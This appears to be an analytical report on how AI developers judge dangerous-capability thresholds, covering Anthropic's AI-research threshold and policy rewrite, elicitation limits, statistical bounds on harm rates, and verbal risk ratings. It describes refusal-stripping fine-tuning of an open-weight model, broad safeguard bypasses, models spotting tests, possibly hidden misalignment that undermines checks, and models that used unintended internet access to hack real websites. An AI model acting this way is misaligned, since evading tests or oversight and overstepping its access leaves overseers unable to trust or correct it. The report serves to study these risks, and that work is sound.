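Anthropic uses three standards of evidence for the doubling route. The company must "observe or expect" the doubling, so a forecast is enough. It need only consider it "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, but it must consider it "likely" that a continuation of the trend would bring even faster progress. The threshold therefore depends both on what the company considers likely and on what it cannot rule out.

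In autumn 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic discussed the threshold in its prospectus. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the wording from the original filing to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The filings and the system cards for Anthropic's models show how the company's position changed over ten weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
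|---|---|---|
| 1 September | System card for Mythos 5.1 | The model's effect on the pace of research is "in line with current trends" |
| 26 October | Original prospectus | The company might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and has missed an acceleration before |
| 9 November | System card for Mythos 5.2 | The model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
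| 10 November | Second amendment | The company has met the threshold |

The last two statements are compatible because the system card is about one model and the amendment is about the pace of Anthropic's research. The company based its finding on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and said it had not relied on observations of current models. Zinner explains that waiting for observations would be risky, because the research behind faster progress has already happened by the time benchmarks show it.

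METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. It separately studied the pace of progress at Anthropic, with much more access to internal information. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as in the past, would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The comparison period was March 2024 to October 2025, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.)

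When the estimated acceleration is about a factor of 2 and the threshold is 2, the standard of proof determines whether a developer declares the threshold met. A developer that required confidence would still have been waiting in November, because 1.3 remained credible, while one that acted on what it could not rule out might have declared it met months earlier. In its August risk report, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which read the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures and considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

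Outsiders cannot check the forecast behind the November finding. Zinner notes that the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects, or when. METR saw forecasts for future models but could not publish them because of Anthropic's redactions.

The threshold does not oblige Anthropic to pause. At this level, the company plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep complete logs of its AI development and examine its models systematically for harmful tendencies. It also planned to become better at finding jailbreaks than the participants in its public reward programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company completed that work for its biological weapons classifiers on 6 October, before it declared the threshold met.

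So far the declaration has placed few visible burdens on Anthropic. The company had released Mythos 5.2 the day before (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and it wrote in its amendment that it was still "evaluating the implications". The distinction between a model and a trend also matters in practice, because the policy requires a full outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a model that crosses this threshold. Anthropic maintains that Mythos 5.2 does not cross it.

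### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic made its November finding under rules it had rewritten on 24 February 2026. Under the previous policy, it had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. This implied it would pause if it could not build the safeguards in time. In the new policy, Anthropic removed that language and separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry.

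Anthropic had expected its thresholds to be clear moments when it could use evidence of danger to persuade governments and competitors to act. Instead, models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", approaching the thresholds without clearly passing them. That was enough for Anthropic to adopt safeguards itself, but it was a weak case for asking others to do the same. A company may be willing to act on a 5% chance of danger, while a government more worried about losing an economic race may want much stronger evidence.

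Higher thresholds would also have required much more demanding precautions. Anthropic cites the research institute RAND, which considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and thinks developers would probably need help from national security agencies. If a false alarm became ten times as bad while a miss stayed as bad as before, a break-even probability of 5% would rise to 34%. "We cannot rule it out" would then no longer be enough reason to act. But a miss might also be worse at higher capability levels, which would lower the break-even point again.

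Anthropic also argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development. It still promises to delay development in one situation, when it has or is about to have a model that crosses the AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

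The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since that could have forced it to adopt very costly safeguards or to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) lists this among the company's reasons for rewriting the policy. If a rule imposes heavy consequences when assessors are in doubt, they may be less willing to admit doubt, which makes the estimates the rule depends on less reliable.

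A decision from the same month shows why this was a concern. On 10 February, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that "confidently ruling out" the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would have liked. Similar doubts about Opus 4's biology capabilities had led it to apply the stricter safeguards. This time it found the model below the threshold but still published a report on the risk of sabotage. Two weeks later, the rewrite removed the threshold. Outsiders could not easily have told whether the incentive affected the finding, and none of this shows that it did.

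### The dispute over the rewrite

Critics replied that Anthropic had weakened its commitments just as they were about to matter. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blog post on the change, accuses the company of abandoning many promises, including a promise not to proceed if that would be dangerous. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter recalled Anthropic employees describing the old policy as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to.

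The old promise was less firm than many people believed. From its second version, the policy had included a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund, AI governance researchers at GovAI, think Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the commitment was binding.

Anthropic used to promise strong future safeguards but allowed itself to weaken them if competitors did not match them. Now it promises less by default and will do more if competitors do too, or if it has a clear lead. It has turned its commitment to protect its models from theft by state-backed hackers into a recommendation for the industry. It also no longer commits to writing a full case, when a model reaches the AI research threshold, that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels, although its risk reports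 may include some of the same material.

Williams and Freund worry that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. If a company paused, people would notice and might act, but Williams and Freund expect much less reaction to a report in which a company rates the risk as unacceptably high and releases the model anyway. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return. SaferAI's researchers had already found in 2025 that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and warned that companies that measure their risk relative to competitors could all lower their standards together.

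The rewrite also has advantages. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to try to match any competitor's more effective ones if the cost was similar. Its risk reports now cover some models that only its own staff use, and explain why it decided to proceed. In an April update, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Williams and Freund reacted badly to the new policy at first but came to see it more positively. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. But they point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

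Much of the disagreement is about how likely Anthropic was to keep its old promise to pause. If it would never have paused, removing the promise did little to reduce safety and made it easier for the company to be candid. But if there was even a modest chance that it would have paused, the rewrite removed a safeguard that would have mattered most in the worst cases. November's declaration partly supports both sides. Anthropic announced that it had met its AI research threshold, which it might have been reluctant to do if it then had to pause. But the announcement changed little about what the company did, as the critics had feared. The share sale complicates this evidence because investors can sue over misleading omissions in a prospectus, which gave Anthropic a separate reason to be open.

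In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies all adopt the same limits, based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work on shared measures. Companies can measure loss far more precisely than the ability to help build a weapon, so there would be less dispute about whether a model had crossed a limit. But loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a model could stay below the limit and still become more dangerous.

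## What can tests show about the worst a model can do?

Companies decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold mostly by testing it. A test score is a lower bound on what the model can do, because passing a test proves that the model has an ability, but a model may fail only because the testers did not find a way to elicit the ability.

### Why scores understate ability

Elicitation is the effort to draw out the most a model can do. Testers can word the instructions better, give the model tools such as a web browser, let it reason for longer, or allow it many attempts. Anyone with the model's weights can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrow kind of task. Any of these methods may raise the score, and an attacker may try something the developer did not.

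Even the software that testers use to run a model can affect its measured performance. METR (2026) measures a task's length by how long it takes a human, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half of the time. After METR switched testing software, its estimate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78 on the same tasks, and its estimate for GPT-4o fell from 9.2 minutes to 6. METR thinks the old software got slightly better performance from these two models. The difference almost vanished on a newer set of tasks.

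A model's failure on a test should reassure a developer more if the test was likely to reveal the ability in a model that had it. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can help a novice make a weapon. If the test would detect that ability 60% of the time, a failure lowers the probability to 29%, compared with 5% for a test that would detect it 95% of the time. Repeating the weaker test may not lower the probability further, because the model may fail every time for the same reason, such as not being given a tool it needs.

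To better estimate the most a model can do, developers test versions that never refuse, since attackers may find a way around refusals. They can also leave a safety margin for better elicitation. Suppose a threshold corresponds to a score of 80% on some test and a model scores 60%. If better elicitation has never added more than 15 points to such a score, the model is probably below the threshold. If it has sometimes added 25, the developer can't rule out that the model reaches the threshold. Even with a margin based on past gains, a new technique may still add more than any earlier one did.

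Developers can also argue from low scores by comparing a new model with an older one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry association's report on current practice, explains that a new model is probably safe if it scores consistently lower than one the developer has already judged safe. Poor elicitation matters less in this comparison, provided it lowers both models' scores equally. But developers can't use the comparison to show that the most capable model of its day is safe. For that model, they look for a bottleneck, such as laboratory skill, that would stop an attacker who had the model's help. If they can't find one, they can simulate much of the attack with volunteers, some with the model and some without it.

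### OpenAI's worst-case study

Elicitation matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and alter them. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, relevant data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

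They trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero. They also trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking. They compared these versions with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold, and with open-weight models from three Chinese developers.

The biology training made a large difference on some tests. On long written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the altered version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The altered version fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, although the researchers had trained it for that task. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse than o3 on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit, it matched o3 on average and scored 3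 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 model.

The hacking training had little effect. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, no model succeeded without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management, that training on hacking did not fix. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live system probably could not.

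According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model had not reached High in either field. OpenAI then released the weights.

The study is much better evidence than a test of the released model would have been, but it did not find the upper limit of what the model can do. Wallace and colleagues explain that a real attacker might do better because the study's training data was small and left out some skills, its tools were simple, and they did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Attackers can also keep the weights and apply techniques that nobody had in 2025.

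The comparison with other open-weight models has the opposite bias. The researchers did not give those models the same dangerous training, so the study probably overstates how far gpt-oss was ahead of them. Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying only on such comparisons, because a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release appearing to matter.

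### The rule of three

Some tests count how often a model does something harmful, such as giving a dangerous answer. If it never does so in n trials, the true rate may still be above zero. When the rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

By the statistical rule of three, the rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 1% after 300 trials without a harmful answer. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the rate by the number of uses to find the expected number of harmful answers. At a rate of 1%, ten million similar uses would produce 100,000 harmful answers.

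| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the rate | Harmful answers in ten million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

To bring the bound down to a single harmful answer, the developer would need three times as many tests as there will be uses. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites software engineering work from 1993 on the same problem of how many trials it takes to demonstrate a very small probability of failure.

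The figure of 100,000 is an upper bound, not a forecast. Suppose an assessor starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After 300 clean trials, the most likely rate is zero, the median is 0.23%, the expected value is 0.33% and the 95th percentile is 1%. The same test therefore supports a most-likely estimate of zero harmful answers and an expected value of about 33,000. An assessor with good reason to think the model is safe would start by giving more weight to low rates and end with lower figures.

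Clean results are much more informative about common harms than about rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a test with 520 prompts and an assessor who initially thinks two possible harm rates equally likely. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 7%. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it lowers that probability only to 44%. Kaur checked eight sets of tests and found them large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

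Better attacks can make up for a shortage of trials. Suppose a team of testers breaks an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. By Kaur's calculation, one failed attempt by that team is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts are for telling a rate of 0.1% from 0.05%. The failed attempt is informative only because the team's two success rates differ. If the team broke safe and unsafe models equally often, its failure would not help distinguish them.

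### When the rule fails

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, that the testers recognise every harmful answer, and that the model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere.

Trials are often less independent than they look. If a developer words each of 30 questions in ten ways, it has 300 prompts. But if the wording never affects the model's behaviour, the developer has only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 1%.

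A reader who sees a published result of "0%" can't calculate a bound without knowing how many trials there were and how the developer chose them. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results that developers reported. An OpenAI result came from repeated runs at one task, while an Anthropic result counted tasks that the model could try 30 times each. In a report on Google's Gemini, attempts ranged from 5 to 30 per task.

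Developers can also mislead themselves by retesting. Suppose a model's harm rate is 1%, and after every harmful answer its developer applies a patch that does nothing and starts a new set of 300 trials. The developer has about a 50% chance of getting a set with no harmful answers within 14 attempts. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a safer stopping rule, based on an upper bound on the chance of a new kind of failure. The bound stays valid however long testing continues, so the developer can stop once it is low enough. The method still requires every input to come from one fixed distribution.

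Real users also send requests outside such a distribution. Suppose the 300 clean trials represent 99% of real use, and nobody thought to test the requests in the other 1%. The model might give harmful answers to all of those, so the bound on its overall rate of harmful answers doubles to about 2%. Attackers make the mismatch worse because they search for untested requests.

If a dangerous model recognises tests and behaves well during them, it is as likely as a safe model to produce a clean result, so more trials add no information. Kaur notes that combining different kinds of test may not help either, because a model that is hiding something can do so in all of them. When Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, evaluated a Claude 4.6 model, the model often remarked that it was in a test, and Apollo concluded that the results were not reliable evidence of whether the model was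 aligned.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Another way to measure a model's danger is to see what people can do with its help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks based on the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

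The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Because the interval includes 1, the difference is not statistically significant.

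"No significant difference" means that the results are compatible with AI having no effect, but it does not exclude a large benefit. The interval runs from AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6, which would raise it from 6.6% to about 17%. A company could truthfully report that the trial found no significant benefit, even though the trial did not rule out a doubling. A tenfold benefit would be hard to reconcile with the results.

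The trial was less informative than its designers had hoped because so few people finished. They had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect if AI had doubled the odds of success. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Both predictions were much too high, but the benefit they implied, a factor of 2.25, is inside the interval.

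Hong and colleagues then combined the data from all five tasks, in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability of some benefit. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. Together these results suggest the models helped a little.

If the uncertainty about this estimate is roughly lognormal, there is about a 14% chance that AI more than doubles the success rate. A developer whose danger threshold is a doubling would take precautions if its break-even probability were 5%, but not if it were 20%.

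Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of worst-case risk. Participants had only four hours of training in using the models and often struggled to get accurate answers, so more skilled users might benefit more. In other ways the trial was easier than a real attack, since participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project.

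The models also dated from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. The upper limit of 2.6 therefore does not apply to the much stronger models of late 2026.

### Tests that models have outgrown

A test is saturated when the best models pass nearly all of it. It still shows what they can do, but it no longer shows the limits of their ability. OpenAI's Astra saturated ExploitBench by scoring 100%.

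A developer trying to rule out a dangerous ability needs an upper bound on what a model can do, but METR's measurements show that saturated tests estimate this bound least precisely. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but its tests still contained few tasks that the newest models could not do. Claude Opus 4.6 was released soon afterwards. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the model could complete tasks of about 12 hours half of the time, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is a little under half of the estimate, while the upper end is more than five times as high.

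Testers usually respond by writing harder tasks, but calibrating these takes a lot of human labor. Someone has to spend a month on a month-long task to measure how long it takes a person. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. It includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of their designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these can distinguish between strong models again, but people must use judgement to grade them, and a failure may still reflect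 poor elicitation.

Evaluators can also examine how a model performs in its developer's own work. Anthropic has surveyed its staff about this, and METR studied the company's internal evidence in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Such evidence is closer to real use than a test is, but harder for outsiders to check. Much of what METR saw had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

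More than 100 scientists, company researchers and officials attended a conference in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Their consensus, published in July, is that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, so most evaluations underestimate worst-case risk. They call this a "conservative" bias, but OpenAI uses the word for scores that err on the high side.

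The participants had good evidence that testers miss things. In a 2025 competition, attackers found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use. Testers can miss less by removing a model's refusals, giving it tools or making small changes to its weights. Even so, the participants concluded that no established method can estimate a model's worst-case risk with high confidence.

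## What do "low" and "very low" mean in company risk reports?

Since tests cannot show the worst a model might do, a developer rating the model's overall risk has to add judgement to the test results. Anthropic publishes such ratings in words rather than numbers, and nearly all so far have been "low" or "very low".

### Ratings without a scale

Anthropic wrote its first risk report as a practice run in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would take misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the phrase means the models "do not pose a significant risk" of such actions, but "significant" is also undefined.

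In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risks from sabotage and from known chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated automated research "very low" and novel weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition of the company's report, Mowshowitz doubts that anyone has strictly defined the line between "very low" and "low".

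Parts of Anthropic's February report suggest that its ratings are expected values. Anthropic used them to argue that its work passes a cost-benefit test, which calls for expected values. It also reasoned about expected harm in a footnote, explaining that if sabotage made a global catastrophe 50% more likely, the expected harm from sabotage would be about half that of the catastrophe risks themselves. But the rating for novel weapons, "low, but with substantial uncertainty", doesn't fit this reading. An expected value already takes uncertainty into account, so the rating sounds more like a median with a warning that the true risk could be much higher.

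"Very low" also covers a wide range. For automated research, Anthropic applied it both to the risk from its own systems and to the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. With ten such developers, the second risk could be about ten times the first. In another assessment, Anthropic rated a model's risk "very low, but higher than for" previous models, which could mean an increase of a tenth or a tenfold increase.

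### A survey of 16 employees

METR examined the evidence behind the February rating for automated research. The threat is that AI speeds up science, especially AI research, so much that it upsets the balance of power or lets models with dangerous goals cause great harm. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research. In the body of the report, Anthropic wrote that this was enough to consider the risk "low for the time being", but its summary table listed the risk as "very low".

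Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, which METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes in detail. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest answer respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

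An employee who thought the chance was 40% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1%, so the answers show only which outcome each employee considered more likely. Suppose a model that could do this job would bring a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. If the chance that Opus 4.6 is such a model is 40%, the risk is 4 in 10,000. If the chance is 0.5%, the risk is 5 in a million, 80 times lower. Both chances are "under 50%", but a company might reasonably call only the second risk "very low".

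Five of the 16 employees first chose something higher than the lowest answer. If all 16 had chosen the lowest answer straight away, that would have suggested that most of them were well below 50%, since opinions usually vary. Anthropic contacted the five directly and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

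That was not quite accurate, because one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR summarized the result as 15 people putting the chance below 50% after the follow-ups and one not answering. METR published two versions of its review in May, one written in anticipation of Anthropic's corrections. It recommends the original version, in which it treats the miscounted answer as a significant problem.

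Following up on only the high answers can also bias the result. Some employees may have answered "unlikely" because they imagined a harder threshold than the question set, but nobody asked them to reconsider. People may also feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five employees, though it received only summaries of the exchanges.

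The wording may have pushed answers down too. Staff read in the survey's opening line that it was a main input for "ruling out or in" the next safety level, and the table containing the key question was about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered the wording, the follow-ups and the small sample minor issues. It was more worried about the wide range covered by the lowest answer and about whether staff can judge these things at all. In METR's trials with software developers, people had been poor judges of how AI affected their work. It expected them to be especially poor at judging what a model they had barely used could do with better elicitation.

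Anthropic's argument did have a safety margin. A model that can replace an entry-level researcher is still a long way from automating research as a whole, so the chance of the second could be tiny even with a 40% chance of the first. METR replied that the danger could arrive before full automation. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress could become much faster even if people still chose the direction of research. METR also thought Anthropic was probably right to assume that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, but wanted an argument for it.

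METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the months since the model's release, in which nobody had credibly reported that it was automating a dangerous field of science. The lack of reports is better evidence here than it is for rare catastrophes, because many users would have tried to automate their research, and a model that could do so would have succeeded often enough for someone to notice. But Anthropic did not have this later evidence when it published the rating, and METR would probably have disagreed with the rating on the February evidence alone.

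For future surveys, METR proposed adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting staff enter any percentage. In the example above, an answer below 1% would limit the risk to 1 in 100,000, if the staff were right. METR also asked for more respondents, neutral wording and evidence that could reveal a change earlier, such as trends in algorithmic efficiency and AI research spending.

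### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic offered more evidence on automated research in August. Mowshowitz describes a test called CoBench, in which models look for the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Anthropic's best internal model, Model 2, solved 62.8% of them, and Anthropic thought a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%. This is more useful than "under 50%" because readers can see how far the model is from the threshold, though they have to trust Anthropic's guess about where the threshold is. Anthropic's evidence on other fields was weaker, and its estimate that AI had sped up robotics research by 10% came from one interview.

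The August report rated the risk "low". A blog post about it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes the rating as staying at "low" with less conviction, but it was a rise from the "very low" in the February table. Anthropic had used both terms in February, so a reader cannot tell from the words whether its assessment had changed.

Anthropic also had no agreed figure for one of the two probabilities behind its rating. The overall risk is the chance that AI automates research multiplied by the chance that this leads to catastrophe. The company wrote that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood" of very large effects, and it called them at least plausible once AI can do nearly everything people do in research. So "low" seems to have meant mostly that Anthropic thought this degree of automation was still some way off.

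The most misleading statement was Anthropic's public claim that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under 2, and that the company thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public version presented a central estimate in words that most people would read as an upper bound. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

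METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold of 2, but agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. These conclusions are compatible because the threshold is only an early warning. A doubling in the pace of progress is far short of the runaway process that most concerns Anthropic, in which automation multiplies the effective scale of AI development by between a thousand and ten billion within a year.

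METR's measurements show how hard it is to put bounds on the pace of progress. In its main analysis of benchmark scores, which included newer models, METR estimated that progress after October 2025 was about 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so it would be overconfident to quote 1.5 as a lower bound.

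Staff opinion remained hard to interpret. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average, which METR treated as very loose evidence. That figure may be compatible with overall progress only doubling. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that progress also depends on computing power for training and experiments, which AI assistance does not increase. By her rough calculation, researchers would have to work about ten times as fast for overall progress to double and stay at that pace.

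### How Anthropic calculated misalignment risk

Anthropic was much more explicit about misalignment in August, when it defined the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour that its safeguards fail to prevent. For this threat at least, readers know that the rating is supposed to describe an expected value.

The company divided misalignment into three types. Known misalignment is the kind it has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment is either pervasive, appearing across a broad range of situations, or context-dependent, appearing only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each type, the risk is a product of three factors:

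Risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm not prevented

Anthropic gave its estimates in words. It judged expected harm from known misalignment and from context-dependent misalignment to be low, though it was less confident about the context-dependent type. It judged severe pervasive misalignment to be "very unlikely". It thought its safeguards were likely to prevent catastrophic harm from the first two types, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent it from pervasive misalignment.

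The numbers in the table below are invented to show how the calculation works. "Expected harm" here means the chance of causing one catastrophe if nothing prevents it.

| Type of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Share not prevented | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.1% | 1 in 10 | 50% | 5 in 100,000 |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0.5 in 100,000 |

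The total is 6.5 in 100,000. More than three quarters of it comes from pervasive misalignment, even though this almost certainly does not exist in the example. A most-likely estimate would leave out pervasive misalignment.

All of this depends on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to be good at deliberately undermining the checks on them. If they were good at it, the absence of alarming evidence would be much less reassuring, and Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail too. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the first claim is wrong, and that the risk would then be 1 in 100. The expected risk is now:

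0.98 × 6.5 in 100,000 + 0.02 × 1 in 100 ≈ 26 in 100,000

That is four times the figure in the table. Most of the risk now comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

### Why the rating rose

Anthropic rated misalignment risk "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent cybersecurity incidents, although it thought its argument "likely still" supported "very low". The higher rating could mean either that the expected harm had gone up or that Anthropic was adding a safety margin to an unchanged estimate.

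If the incidents made Anthropic less sure of its argument, the expected harm did go up. In the example, raising the chance that the first claim is wrong from 2% to 5% raises the expected risk from 26 to 56 in 100,000. The estimate from the argument alone is still 6.5 in 100,000. A company could then truthfully say both that its argument supports "very low" and that the risk is "low".

The incidents were relevant because much of the argument depends on Anthropic noticing when something goes wrong. Mowshowitz points to an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three cases. Anthropic found this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. This should reduce confidence that the company would have noticed severe misalignment.

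The wording is closer to describing a safety margin. According to Mowshowitz's rendering, Anthropic chose "low" in "an abundance of caution", a phrase people usually use when they are acting more carefully than their best estimate requires. If Anthropic was doing that, the rating is neither an expected value nor an upper bound, because the company did not say how large the margin was or how confident the margin made it. The rating would also be hard to compare with the "low" for automated research, where Anthropic mentioned no margin.

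The first reading fits Anthropic's definition of risk better. To confirm it, readers would need to know how likely the company thinks it is that its argument is wrong, and how bad the outcome would be if it were. In February, Anthropic rated novel weapons "low" and stated the uncertainty beside the rating, whereas in August it let the uncertainty change the rating.

Mowshowitz found another reason why the overall risk could not be "very low". The three types cover only misalignment that arises naturally, and Anthropic separately judged the risk that somebody deliberately engineers misalignment to be "low". The overall risk includes that risk, so it had to be at least "low".

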